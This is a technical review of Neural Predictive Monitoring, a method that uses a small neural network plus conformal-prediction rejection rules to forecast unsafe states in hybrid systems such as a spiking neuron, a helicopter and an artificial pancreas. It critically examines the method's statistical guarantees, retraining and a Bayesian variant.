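# Neural Predictive Monitoring for hybrid systems, by Nicola Paoletti and colleagues

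## Predicting unsafe states while a system runs

Neural Predictive Monitoring (NPM) is a method for forecasting whether a running computer-controlled physical system can reach an unsafe state within a set time. A small neural network makes the forecast, and a second step rejects forecasts that are likely to be wrong. The second step uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique for attaching error rates to any model's outputs. Luca Bortolussi, Francesca Cairoli, Nicola Paoletti, Scott Smolka and Scott Stoller introduced NPM in *Neural Predictive Monitoring*, a paper at the Runtime Verification 2019 conference, and extended it in a 2021 journal article, *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*. They claim that NPM catches almost all of the network's errors, and that the forecast and check together take only milliseconds.

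### Hybrid automata and reachability

NPM applies to hybrid systems, whose state changes continuously but also jumps between discrete modes. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the temperature changes smoothly while the heater switches on and off. The formal model is a hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes, continuous variables, a set of initial states, and a set of possible jumps. Each mode has differential equations and an invariant, a condition that must hold while the automaton stays in that mode. Each jump has a guard, the condition under which it may happen, and a reset, which gives the variables their new values.

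The running example of Bortolussi and colleagues is a model of a spiking neuron, with one mode, one jump and two variables. The variable v₂ is the neuron's electrical potential, and v₁ is a slower quantity that pulls the potential down:

dv₂/dt = 0.04v₂² + 5v₂ + 140 − v₁ + I

dv₁/dt = a(b·v₂ − v₁)

The constants are a = 0.02, b = 0.2 and I = 40. When v₂ reaches 30, the neuron fires and the automaton jumps, which drops v₂ to c = −65 and raises v₁ by d = 8. The unsafe set D contains every state with v₂ ≤ −68.5, where the potential has fallen below its resting range.

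Whether the neuron reaches an unsafe state after a spike depends on the value of v₁ that the spike leaves behind. Just after a spike, at v₂ = −65, the first equation reduces to dv₂/dt = 24 − v₁, so the potential falls if v₁ is above 24. If v₁ starts at 30, the potential falls below −68.5 in less than one unit of time. If it starts at 26, v₁ decays fast enough that the potential bottoms out near −67 and rises again. The boundary between safe and unsafe starting values lies somewhere between 26 and 30. The difficulty of forecasting is in locating boundaries like this one, usually in more than two dimensions.

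Time-bounded reachability is the general form of the question. Given an automaton, an unsafe set D, a state x and a time bound T, the problem is to decide whether any trajectory that starts at x enters D within time T. The state x is positive if one does and negative otherwise. For the neuron, T is 20.

No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it can reach an unsafe state within a given time. Even with a time bound, an automaton can make an unlimited number of jumps in a single unit of time. Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues used this fact to prove the result in *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011). They begin with a two-counter machine, a simple computer that has only two whole-number counters but can run any program. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine halts. They schedule step i at time 1 − 1/4ⁱ, so every step happens before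 time 1. A counter that holds n at step i becomes a continuous variable with the value 1/4ⁱ⁺ⁿ. During each step, the automaton divides this variable by 4 to keep the counter the same, divides it by 16 to add one, and leaves it unchanged to subtract one. The automaton reaches its goal within one time unit exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could decide bounded reachability could also decide halting.

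This construction needs variables that can both rise and fall. Brihaye and colleagues found that the problem becomes decidable for rectangular automata with non-negative rates, in which each variable's rate of change stays within a fixed interval and is never negative. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) reports that the problem is still NEXPTIME-complete for this class, so the worst-case computing time grows very rapidly with the size of the problem.

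Practical tools get around undecidability by accepting approximate answers. In *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) limit both the number of jumps and the time, and allow a small numerical tolerance δ. Their tool, dReach, uses dReal, a solver for logical formulas over the real numbers. An answer of "safe" is exact within those limits. An answer of "δ-unsafe" means only that the system would reach the unsafe set under some perturbation no larger than δ. The checks they report took from 0.03 seconds to about six minutes on a desktop processor, and those for a quadcopter took 2.4 to 13.8 seconds. Processors have improved since 2014, but a check that takes seconds is too slow for predicting where a quadcopter will be in the next few seconds.

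Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that tight reachability analysis of nonlinear systems is still typically too computationally heavy to run online, so engineers usually do it in advance. One exception is the design in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), which computes reachable sets for an autonomous vehicle as it drives, though only over short time horizons.

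### Predictive monitoring and the Simplex architecture

Predictive monitoring repeatedly answers the reachability question at runtime, each time from the system's current state. Ordinary runtime verification detects a violation when it happens or afterwards, whereas a predictive monitor must warn of it beforehand. The task is easier than design-time verification in one respect, because it starts from a single known state and usually looks only a short way ahead. But the monitor must answer on time, often on modest hardware.

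Bortolussi and colleagues mainly intend neural predictive monitoring for use in Simplex, a control architecture from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its parts. An advanced controller runs the system in normal conditions. It performs well but is uncertified, and it may contain bugs or machine-learned components. A simpler baseline controller is certified to keep the system safe. A decision module monitors the state and hands control to the baseline controller when danger is imminent. In the paper's example, a ground rover explores under its advanced controller until the battery falls to a threshold, and then the baseline controller drives it back to the last power station it visited.

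A predictive monitor can supply the forecast that triggers the switch, but it can make two kinds of error. A false positive, which is a negative state classified as positive, reduces performance because the system falls back to the cautious controller unnecessarily. A false negative, which is a positive state classified as negative, leaves the advanced controller running when the system may be heading for an unsafe state.

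Simplex depends on the baseline controller still being able to rescue the system, as Jäger and colleagues stress, so a correct forecast of danger is of little use if it comes too late for the baseline controller to recover. A designer can address this by choosing D to contain every state from which the baseline controller could not recover, and T to cover the time until the next decision. The advanced controller may then keep running in any negative state. The safety argument for the whole system therefore depends on the choice of D, even though the forecasting problem is the same for any D.

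### Neural State Classification

NPM's forecaster comes from an earlier method. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018), Phan, Paoletti and colleagues proposed doing the slow reachability analysis in advance on many thousands of sample states and training a neural network to approximate the results. The network then takes about a millisecond to run, however long the analysis took.

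Phan and colleagues first sample states outside the unsafe set, in one of three ways. Uniform sampling gives every state the same chance of being chosen. It works badly when few states are positive, because the training data then contains hardly any of them. Balanced sampling produces equal numbers of positive and negative states. To find positive states, they build a reversed automaton, with the equations of motion negated and the jumps inverted, and run it from random unsafe states for up to time T. Any safe state it reaches is positive, because the forward system can follow the same path back to the unsafe state. Dynamics-aware sampling simulates the system from its initial states and draws each state about as often as the simulations visit it. This best matches the states expected in deployment, but the data is very unbalanced, so they use it for training only in combination with one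 of the other two.

Next, a reachability oracle labels each state. For a deterministic system, the oracle is a simulator that follows the state's only trajectory and detects whether it enters D. For a nondeterministic system, the oracle is dReal, which takes up to two queries. The first tries to prove that no trajectory from the state reaches D, and if it succeeds, the state is labeled negative. Otherwise, the second tries to refute that claim, and if it succeeds, the state is labeled positive. Both can fail because of the tolerance δ. Phan and colleagues planned to label such undecided states positive as a precaution, but none arose in their experiments. The case for a neural substitute is strongest for nondeterministic systems, since simulating one trajectory of a deterministic system often takes little computation.

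The network is tiny by current standards, with three hidden layers of ten neurons each. It outputs f₁(x), the likelihood that state x is positive, and predicts class F(x) = 1 if that likelihood is at least a threshold θ, normally 0.5. Training on 20,000 labelled states took between 2 and 19 seconds.

The last step is a test on 10,000 fresh states. With uniform sampling, Phan and colleagues obtained these results for their main type of network, using a million training states for the two hardest systems:

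| System | Unsafe condition | Training states | Accuracy | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neuron | potential at or below −68.5 | 20,000 | 99.81% | 0.10% |
| Inverted pendulum | more than 45° from vertical | 20,000 | 99.98% | 0% |
| Quadcopter | altitude zero or less | 20,000 | 99.83% | 0.10% |
| Cruise control | at least 1 m/s below set speed | 20,000 | 99.95% | 0.01% |
| Powertrain | air–fuel ratio over 50% off target | 1,000,000 | 99.25% | 0.33% |
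| Helicopter | altitude zero or less | 1,000,000 | 99.92% | 0.04% |

With only 20,000 training states, accuracy was 96.68% on the powertrain and 98.49% on the helicopter, which has 29 variables. So the method can work on harder systems, but the oracle then has to label far more states.

The false-negative column gives false negatives as a share of all test states, not of the positive ones. If one state in ten were positive, a rate of 0.33% would mean that the network missed about one dangerous state in thirty. Even with no false negatives among 10,000 test states, the 99% confidence interval for the rate extends to 0.06%. All of these figures also depend on how the states are sampled. When Phan and colleagues added dynamics-aware samples to the uniform training data and tested on such samples, accuracy rose to 100% on the powertrain but fell to 99.14% on cruise control.

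Paoletti and colleagues tried two ways of reducing false negatives. One was to lower the threshold θ, so that the network classifies a state as positive on weaker evidence. For the neuron, a threshold of 0.06 eliminated all false negatives on the test set but lowered accuracy by 0.37 percentage points. For the powertrain, a threshold of 0.34 cut the false-negative rate from 0.0033 to 0.0021.

The other is adversarial retraining, in which a genetic algorithm searches for states where the network's output and the true label disagree most. The algorithm improves a population of candidate states by selection and mutation. The false negatives it finds are added to the training data and the network is retrained, until the search finds no more. Phan and colleagues prove that this process eliminates false negatives with high probability, provided that the search always finds one when one exists and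 that the network fits all the positive examples it has been given. On the neuron, quadcopter and helicopter, five to ten rounds removed the false negatives but slightly increased the number of false positives.

On the powertrain, however, the search was still finding about 70 new false negatives per round after 150 rounds. The false-negative rate had fallen from 0.33% to 0.15%, the highest of the six systems after tuning, while the false-positive rate had risen from 0.48% to 2.89%. Per 10,000 states, that is 18 fewer missed dangers and 241 more false alarms, or about 13 extra false alarms for each additional danger caught. Both remedies push the boundary outwards everywhere, including where the network was right.

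Suppose a monitor with a false-negative rate of 0.0015 makes ten forecasts a second. If the states it encountered resembled the test states, it would miss a danger about 54 times an hour, and the operator could not tell from the rate which 54 of the 36,000 forecasts were wrong. The oracle is too slow to check each forecast, which is why a network was trained in the first place. Bortolussi and colleagues therefore kept the classifier and looked for a way to judge each forecast separately at runtime, without knowing the true answer.

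## How NPM decides which predictions to reject

NPM compares each new prediction with its predictions for states that the oracle has already labelled. Bortolussi and colleagues keep some of these states out of training to measure how much likelihood the network usually gives the correct label. A prediction is suspect if the network gives it an unusually low likelihood, and conformal prediction quantifies how unusually low the likelihood is.

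### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. The original form retrains the model for every new test case. NPM uses inductive conformal prediction, which needs less computation because it trains the model only once, and which sets aside a calibration set. Bortolussi and colleagues usually start from 20,000 labelled states and give each a 70% chance of going into the training set. The rest, about 6,000, go into the calibration set.

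Once the network is trained, they compute a nonconformity score for each calibration state x with true label y:

α = 1 − f_y(x)

Here f_y(x) is the likelihood that the network assigns to label y. If the network assigns the true label a likelihood of 0.98, the score is 0.02. If the network predicts the wrong label, the true label's likelihood is below 0.5, so the score is above 0.5.

At runtime nobody knows the true label of the new state, so NPM tries both. For each label y, it computes the score α(y) that the state would have if y were true. It then counts the calibration scores above α(y), a number A, and those exactly equal to it, a number B. With q calibration scores, the p-value of the label is:

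p(y) = (A + θ(B + 1)) / (q + 1)

The number θ, drawn at random between 0 and 1, breaks ties. Each added 1 counts the new state itself. A small p-value is evidence against y because it means few calibration states fit their true labels as badly as the new state would fit y.

The prediction set Γ^ε contains every label whose p-value is greater than the significance level ε. Conformal prediction guarantees that this set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, and the random tie-breaker makes the probability exactly 1 − ε. If y is the true label, then α(y) is one of q + 1 scores that all arose in the same way, so it is equally likely to have any rank among them. Its p-value is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and it falls at or below ε with probability ε. The guarantee holds whatever the quality of the network, but a bad network produces larger and less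 useful sets.

The step about ranks requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration and test examples is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this assumption, but successive states of a running system do not, as Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) acknowledge in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*. It also fails if the system visits different states from those in the calibration set. For example, if a designer calibrates on states drawn uniformly and the system then spends most of its time in a small part of the state space, the guarantee does not apply there.

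### Confidence and credibility

NPM computes a p-value for each of the two labels and uses both to describe a prediction. Credibility, c, is the p-value of the predicted class. Confidence is 1 − γ, where γ is the p-value of the other class. The prediction set contains exactly one label when γ ≤ ε < c. That label is always the predicted one, because the predicted class has the higher likelihood, which gives it the lower score and so the larger p-value.

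Here is an invented example. There are 999 calibration scores, no ties, and θ is 0.5. The network gives a new state a likelihood of 0.9 for "unsafe" and 0.1 for "safe", so the scores are 0.1 for "unsafe" and 0.9 for "safe". Of the calibration scores, 40 are above 0.1, and 2 of those are above 0.9. Then:

p(unsafe) = (40 + 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.0405

p(safe) = (2 + 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.0025

Credibility is 0.0405 and confidence is 0.9975. The prediction set depends on ε:

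| ε | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | "unsafe" and "safe" |
| 0.01 | "unsafe" only |
| 0.05 | empty |

A likelihood of 0.9 is low for this network, which gives the true label a likelihood above 0.9 on 96% of the calibration states. The prediction's credibility is therefore only 0.0405.

### Learning the rejection rule

NPM still needs a cut-off for rejecting predictions. In a preliminary 2019 paper, *Conformal Predictions for Hybrid System State Classification*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues chose one ε for each system by looking at a plot of confidence and credibility. They accepted a prediction only if the prediction set contained a single label.

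In the 2019 conference paper, Bortolussi and colleagues automated the choice. They compute confidence and credibility for every calibration state, leaving out that state's own score. Because they know the true labels, they can mark the states that the network got wrong. They then train support vector classifiers to predict from confidence and credibility whether the network has made an error. A support vector classifier places a boundary between two groups to leave the widest possible gap, with a penalty for each point inside the gap or on the wrong side.

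The conference version trains four linear classifiers, one on confidence and one on credibility for each type of error, and each classifier yields a threshold. For each measure, the rule takes the higher of the false-negative and false-positive thresholds. It rejects a prediction that falls below either of the resulting thresholds. The rule is deliberately conservative. For example, a positive prediction must pass the false-negative thresholds even though it cannot be a false negative.

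In the 2021 journal article, Bortolussi and colleagues train a single classifier on confidence and credibility, treating false positives and false negatives together. They use a radial basis function kernel, which allows a curved decision boundary. A designer who cares mainly about false negatives can train the classifier on those errors alone. The designer also chooses what the system does after a rejection, such as switching to a fail-safe mode or querying the slow oracle if there is time.

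The classifier needs special weights because errors are so rare. If the network gets 25 of 6,000 calibration states wrong, a rule that accepts every prediction is right about 99.6% of the time but catches no errors, so training for plain accuracy could easily produce a useless rule. Bortolussi and colleagues therefore give a missed error a weight of rq/(2n) and the rejection of a correct prediction a weight of q/(2r(q − n)), where q is the number of calibration states, n is the number of errors and r is a strictness setting, normally 1. With 25 errors in 6,000 states, the weights are 120 and about 0.5, so one missed error counts as much as 239 needless rejections. Doubling r would quadruple that ratio.

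These weights are hard to reconcile with a proposition in the conference paper, where Bortolussi and colleagues state that their thresholds minimise the probability of wrongly rejecting or wrongly accepting a prediction. In their proof sketch, they infer this minimal probability of error from the classifier's wide margin and small penalty. But the penalty grows with a point's distance from where it should be, and the weights penalise some mistakes far more than others, whereas every mistake counts equally towards a probability of error.

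In their own results for the spiking neuron, the network made about 42 errors in 10,000 predictions, and the rule rejected 568 predictions, including nearly all of the errors. The rule was wrong about roughly 527 predictions, while a rule that accepted everything would have been wrong about 42. Rejecting that many correct predictions may well be worth it in a safety-critical system, but it does not minimise the quantity in the proposition. In the journal article, Bortolussi and colleagues write of a "(sub-)optimal solution" when they define the rule, though their introduction still calls the criteria optimal, and Cairoli and colleagues write "sub-optimal".

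### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees only the coverage of the prediction sets, although in the conference paper Bortolussi and colleagues attribute NPM's statistical guarantees to its use of confidence and credibility. A user of the monitor would probably want a stronger guarantee than coverage.

Coverage is an average over states, as Paoletti (2025) stressed in *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, a talk at Oxford. Suppose that 5% of states lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a monitor matters most. The prediction sets could be wrong for one in five of these states and still have 99% coverage, provided they are always right elsewhere. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual state without further assumptions, unless its sets are trivially large.

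The guarantee is also an average over both classes. If 2% of states are positive and ε is 0.01, it can hold even when the sets leave out the true label for half of all positive states. Cairoli and colleagues warn that the rarer class tends to have more errors. They describe how to give each class its own guarantee by computing each label's p-value only from calibration examples with that label. In the journal article, Bortolussi and colleagues do this when they apply conformal prediction to the rejection classifier, but they compute the confidence and credibility of the forecasts from the pooled scores, so NPM has no guaranteed limit on false negatives.

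Nor does coverage give the error rate among accepted predictions. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, and the rule with a fixed ε rejects both kinds. In the preliminary paper, Bortolussi and colleagues account for this with a formula from earlier work. If P(e) is the share of empty sets and P(s) the share with one label, the error rate among accepted predictions is:

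ε̂ = (ε − P(e)) / P(s)

If ε is 0.01, no prediction sets are empty, and 80% contain both labels, then 5% of the accepted predictions are wrong, five times the nominal rate. In their experiments few sets contained both labels, so the correction was small. They accepted roughly 29,400 predictions and found one error, compared with about five expected from the formula.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, point out that even this formula is only approximately right for a method like NPM, and only when the calibration set is large. NPM calibrates once and keeps the same calibration set, so its error rate depends on which examples that set happens to contain. Their corrected result therefore has two parameters, an error rate and the probability that the calibration set is good enough to achieve it. This matters at the very small values of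 ε in the preliminary paper, which are just above 1/6,001. At that level the prediction sets depend almost entirely on the highest of 6,000 calibration scores, and a short calculation gives about a 5% chance that their true error rate is more than three times ε.

The learned rules in the conference paper and the journal article are further from any guarantee, because their thresholds do not correspond to one ε fixed in advance and the same calibration data produce the p-values and determine the thresholds. Bortolussi and colleagues prove no bound on the error rate among the predictions that these rules accept, so the evidence for the rules is their test results.

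Confidence is also easy to misread. In the conference paper, Bortolussi and colleagues emphasize a "statistical guarantee" that the prediction is right with probability "at most" 1 − γ. An upper bound offers no assurance, since a prediction that was always wrong would satisfy it. They left this sentence out of the journal article's section on confidence, but the article's introduction still informally describes confidence as the probability that the prediction is correct.

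A prediction's confidence can be much higher than its probability of being correct. In the invented example, confidence was 0.9975. If the network gave its predicted class a likelihood close to 0.9 on 22 of the 999 calibration states and was wrong on 2 of them, then predictions like the new one are wrong about 9% of the time. Confidence is still 0.9975 because γ compares the new state with all 999 calibration states, most of which were easy to classify.

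### Comparison with the network's raw likelihood

With two classes, the formulas imply something that limits what conformal prediction can add. Let m be the likelihood that the network gives to its predicted class. The other class has likelihood 1 − m, so the two scores are 1 − m for the predicted class and m for the other. Ignoring ties:

c = (number of calibration scores above 1 − m, plus θ) / (q + 1)

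γ = (number of calibration scores above m, plus θ) / (q + 1)

The calibration scores are fixed before the monitor runs, so m and the random θ are the only terms in either formula that can change from one state to the next. As m rises, credibility and confidence rise or stay the same. Apart from the effect of θ, two states with the same m get the same credibility and confidence, wherever they lie in the state space.

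The conference paper's rule, with its four classifiers, therefore amounts to a single cut-off on m. The journal version trains on pairs that all lie along one curve, so it can learn only which values of m to reject. Conformal prediction rescales the network's likelihood without adding information about the state.

Bortolussi and colleagues informally describe credibility as how likely a state is to belong to the same distribution as the training data, but with their score, credibility cannot detect that a state is unfamiliar. If the network happens to give an unfamiliar state a likelihood of 0.9999, the state gets high credibility.

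Yet Bortolussi and colleagues report that raw likelihoods detect errors poorly. In the journal article, they argue that a network's likelihoods are badly calibrated, meaning that predictions with a likelihood of 0.9 may not be right 90% of the time. They also cite experiments from their preliminary paper as evidence that the gap between the two likelihoods is a poor guide to errors. That gap, |f₁(x) − f₀(x)|, equals 2m − 1, so it ranks states in the same order as m.

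Bortolussi and colleagues made the comparison by eye. They plotted the gap for test states from three systems, coloured the errors red, and concluded that the gap did not separate the errors well enough, especially for the spiking neuron. They reported no threshold for the gap and no count of the errors it would catch. They also chose ε for the conformal rule by eye, ignoring the colours, but they reported that this rule rejected 43 of the 44 errors in 30,000 test predictions, while rejecting between 0.55% and 4.78% of all predictions.

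A cut-off on the gap, the "naive" measure, could have rejected the same predictions as NPM's rule, including the same errors. At the paper's values of ε, the prediction set leaves out a label almost only when its score is higher than all 6,000 calibration scores. The score of the class not predicted is m, so the rule accepts a prediction when m is above the highest calibration score, with rare exceptions due to θ. If that highest score were 0.97, the rule would accept any prediction with m above 0.97, which means a gap above 0.94.

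A cut-off works even if the scores are badly calibrated, so that a score of 0.97 does not mean a 97% chance of being correct, as long as the errors rank below most of the correct predictions.

The rescaling can still be useful. An accurate network gives nearly every state a likelihood close to 1, so a good cut-off is hard to see on a plot. Credibility spreads these likelihoods out by ranking them against the calibration scores, which may also make it easier for a support vector classifier to find a boundary. Conformal prediction also ties ε to a known error rate for the prediction sets, which a raw likelihood lacks. Measuring how much this helps would require training the same weighted classifier on m alone and comparing the errors the two classifiers catch at the same rejection rate.

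Neither scale helps with an error that the network makes with near-certainty. If the network gives the wrong class a likelihood of 0.9999, confidence and credibility are both high, and a cut-off loose enough to be practical will accept the prediction. The number of errors NPM misses therefore depends on how often its networks are nearly certain of a wrong class.

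## Case studies, retraining and the Bayesian alternative

In the tests that Bortolussi and colleagues ran for the conference paper, NPM's networks rarely predicted a wrong class with near certainty. The rejection rule caught about 99% of the networks' errors but also rejected many correct predictions. The researchers therefore added a retraining procedure to reduce the rejections, and in the journal article they tried a Bayesian measure of uncertainty in place of conformal prediction.

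### The test systems

The conference paper covers five systems, and the journal article adds the inverted pendulum:

| System | Continuous variables | Unsafe set | Time bound T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neuron | 2 | potential at or below −68.5 | 20 |
| Inverted pendulum (2021 only) | 2 | more than 45° from vertical | 5 |
| Artificial pancreas | 6 (9 in 2019) | blood glucose at or below 3.9 mmol/L | 240 |
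| Helicopter | 29 | altitude zero or less | 5 |
| Cruise controller | 3 | at least 1 m/s below set speed | 10 |
| Triple water tank | 3 | level in any tank outside its safe interval | 1 |

The cruise controller and the water tank are nondeterministic, so dReal labels their states. A simulator labels the rest.

All the data come from mathematical models, not from hardware or patients. In the artificial pancreas, the insulin input stays at its basal level, so the simulated pump never reacts to the patient's glucose. Bortolussi and colleagues also did not test NPM on the powertrain, which Phan and colleagues had the most trouble with.

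Every system uses the same network, with three hidden layers of 10 neurons, and the same 70/30 split between training and calibration data. The helicopter has 100,000 labelled states instead of the usual 20,000. The test uses 10,000 further states from the same distribution. For the conference paper, Bortolussi and colleagues ran each experiment five times, training a new network on a new split each time, and averaged the results.

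Across the five systems, the networks' mean accuracy was 99.58%, an average of 208.4 errors in 50,000 predictions. The rejection rule failed to reject an average of 2.0 of those errors. It rejected from 3.46% of predictions on the cruise controller to 9.88% on the helicopter. For each error caught, it made about 14 rejections on the neuron and about 33 on the water tank.

In a Simplex architecture, a rejection could hand control to the baseline controller. At ten forecasts a second, the neuron's rejection rate of 5.68% means a rejection every 1.8 seconds on average. If each one caused a switch, the advanced controller would rarely run for long. In practice, rejections would probably cluster near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, so the interruptions would be less evenly spread.

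### Retraining on uncertain states

More training data would make the network more accurate and reduce the need for rejections. But the network already classifies nearly all random states correctly, so most additional random states would improve it little, and the slow oracle would have to label each one. Active learning instead selects states where the network's predictions are uncertain, which NPM can already identify with its rejection rule.

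The first rejection rule is unreliable, however, because credibility is unstable. An accurate network gives almost every calibration state a score near zero, so a tiny change in a new state's score can move it past thousands of calibration scores. Bortolussi and colleagues trained two networks on the same data for the neuron model and mapped the credibility of every state. Both maps showed low credibility where the networks made errors, but they differed widely elsewhere. A rule that relies on these values rejects too many predictions, so the oracle spends time unnecessarily on easy states.

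They therefore split the procedure into two phases. The first improves the rule that selects states:

1. Draw 100,000 unlabelled states at random (250,000 for the helicopter).
2. Run the network and the current rejection rule on them, and have the oracle label the rejected ones.
3. Add these states temporarily to the calibration set, where they supply many scores well above zero, and learn a new rejection rule.

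The second phase retrains the network:

1. Draw another 200,000 states (500,000 for the helicopter) and select those that the new rule rejects.
2. Have the oracle label them, and divide them between the training and calibration sets in the original proportions.
3. Train a new network on the larger training set, recompute the calibration scores, and learn the final rejection rule.

The first phase narrowed the selection. For the neuron, the original rule rejected 5.68% of test states, while the refined rule picked 5,748 of the 200,000 states in the second pool, or 2.9%. On the other systems, the rate fell to between a third and a half of its original value.

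For comparison, Bortolussi and colleagues added the same number of randomly chosen states to the same two sets. The table gives five-run averages on 10,000 test states:

| System | Errors: initial | Errors: random additions | Errors: active learning | Rejected: initial | Rejected: random additions | Rejected: active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neuron | 41.8 | 29.0 | 8.2 | 5.68% | 3.91% | 1.16% |
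| Artificial pancreas | 51.2 | 42.8 | 10.8 | 6.23% | 5.94% | 1.02% |
| Helicopter | 82.0 | 58.2 | 22.8 | 9.88% | 7.21% | 2.74% |
| Water tank | 18.2 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 5.97% | 4.43% | 0.70% |
| Cruise controller | 15.2 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 3.46% | 5.15% | 0.51% |

Active learning removed 76% of the errors, and random additions 23%. Random additions even raised the rejection rate on the cruise controller.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to random sampling because it leaves out the labels active learning used in the first phase. If the original rule rejected the same share of the first pool as of the test states, the oracle labelled about 5,700 neuron states in each phase of active learning, while random sampling got only about 5,700. On the water tank and the cruise controller, active learning used about two and a half times as many labels as random sampling. The gap in results is so wide that a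 larger random sample would probably not have closed it, but the saving in oracle time is smaller than the table suggests.

Bortolussi and colleagues report in their introduction that the rejection rule missed only 1.4 of 49.4 errors. Those are totals for the five systems after retraining. Before retraining, the rule missed 2.0 of 208.4, so the number of missed errors barely changed, but the share of errors missed rose from about 1% to 3%.

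The mix of missed errors also got worse. Before retraining, 1.8 of the 2.0 were false positives. Afterwards all 1.4 were false negatives, the dangerous kind, and 1.2 of these came from the helicopter, where the networks made 11.6 false negatives on average. The rule thus missed about one in ten of the helicopter's false negatives, compared with 0.2 out of 33.2 before. Over five runs, the totals for all systems amount to one missed false negative before retraining and seven after it. Those counts are too small to establish that retraining made the monitor more dangerous, but they give no sign that it made the monitor safer once the rejection rule is in place. (The text of the paper puts accuracy on accepted predictions at 99.9992% after retraining, but the counts in its table imply about 99.997%.)

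The clear benefit is fewer false alarms and needless rejections, though this comes mostly from the better network. In the neuron case study, the final rule still rejected about 14 predictions for each error it caught, but it rejected fewer in total because there were fewer errors to catch.

In the journal article, Bortolussi and colleagues report that retraining had a similar effect on the conformal version. Rejection rates fell from between 3.46% and 6.75% to between 0.51% and 4.52%, and mean accuracy rose from 99.68% to 99.82%. The retraining figures come from a single run, whereas the comparison of methods before retraining averages five. The lowest rates before and after retraining, 3.46% and 0.51%, exactly match the cruise controller's five-run averages from 2019, which suggests that Bortolussi and colleagues reused some of the earlier results.

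They tried to reduce rejections further by applying conformal prediction a second time, to the rejection classifier itself. This "risky" strategy rejects a forecast only when "error" is the only plausible label at a chosen ε. At ε = 0.03 for the helicopter and 0.057 for the pancreas, it caught as large a share of the errors as the pre-retraining rule, with fewer rejections. But they identified these values from the plotted results and acknowledge that ε needs tuning for each problem. A designer would have to choose ε without knowing how it would perform on new states.

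### The conformal guarantee after retraining

Conformal prediction is valid only if the calibration states are exchangeable with the states on which the monitor is used. Retraining breaks this exchangeability because it fills the calibration set with difficult states while the test states stay the same. In both papers, Bortolussi and colleagues argue that retraining preserves validity because they select the new training and calibration states in the same way, but validity does not require those two sets to match.

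The shift is large. For the neuron, about 1,700 selected states are added to a calibration set of about 6,000 and make up 22% of the new set. Only about 3% of states from the original distribution meet the same selection rule.

Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, three of the five original authors, extended NPM to systems whose state the monitor can observe only partly and with noise in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021). They used the same kind of active learning and acknowledged that after it "the theoretical guarantees of CP are lost", though the coverage they measured went up.

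An increase is expected, because difficult states usually have high nonconformity scores, and adding high scores to the calibration set raises the p-values of every new state's labels. The prediction sets then leave out the true label at a rate below ε. Even if the added states turn out to have low scores, the error rate on the original distribution should stay below about 1.3ε. The original states still make up 78% of the neuron's calibration set, so if a share ε of all the scores lies above some cut-off, at most ε/0.78 of the original states' scores can lie above it. This reasoning ignores the small complication that the original calibration states helped to select the new training data.

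A designer can restore the exact guarantee by drawing a fresh calibration set from the original distribution after retraining. This would require about 6,000 more oracle labels, and the selected states could all go into the training set.

### The Bayesian variant

Confidence and credibility both depend on one number, the network's likelihood for its predicted class, while a Bayesian neural network provides a second. The group first described the Bayesian variant in *Bayesian neural predictive monitoring* (2020), a six-page workshop paper, and the journal article compares it with the conformal variant.

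An ordinary network has one fixed set of weights w. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over weights. It starts from a prior p(w), here a standard normal distribution for each weight, and updates it on the labelled data Z by Bayes' rule:

p(w | Z) = p(Z | w) · p(w) / p(Z)

The result, called the posterior, gives most probability to weights that fit the data well. To make a forecast, the monitor draws 100 sets of weights from the posterior, runs the network with each, and computes the mean and variance of the 100 likelihoods. The variance can add information, since two states with the same mean can have different variances. It should be high in regions without training data, because networks with similar outputs on the training data may have different outputs there.

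Nobody can compute the posterior of such a network exactly, so Bortolussi and colleagues tried two approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a moving particle and simulates its motion. In the long run, the particle visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, but it is hard to tell when the simulation has run for long enough. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, typically Gaussians, and adjusts the means and variances to get as close as possible to the posterior. It scales better to large problems, but the approximation is limited to the chosen family.

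A Gaussian process classifier then uses the mean and variance to estimate the probability that the prediction is wrong, and the monitor rejects the prediction if that probability exceeds a threshold. Paoletti and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the share of errors caught minus the share of correct predictions rejected.

Before retraining, the five-run averages were as follows, with the detection rate first and the rejection rate second:

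| System | Conformal | Variational inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neuron | 100% / 3.95% | 85.76% / 6.04% | 99.24% / 21.84% |
| Inverted pendulum | 100% / 5.37% | 83.81% / 1.46% | 96.70% / 9.68% |
| Artificial pancreas | 100% / 4.97% | 97.17% / 5.36% | 96.73% / 9.34% |
| Helicopter | 97.21% / 6.12% | 84.24% / 13.55% | 91.60% / 16.03% |
| Cruise controller | 100% / 3.63% | 91.15% / 3.67% | 98.04% / 7.75% |
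| Water tank | 100% / 4.40% | 74.92% / 1.06% | 93.30% / 6.56% |

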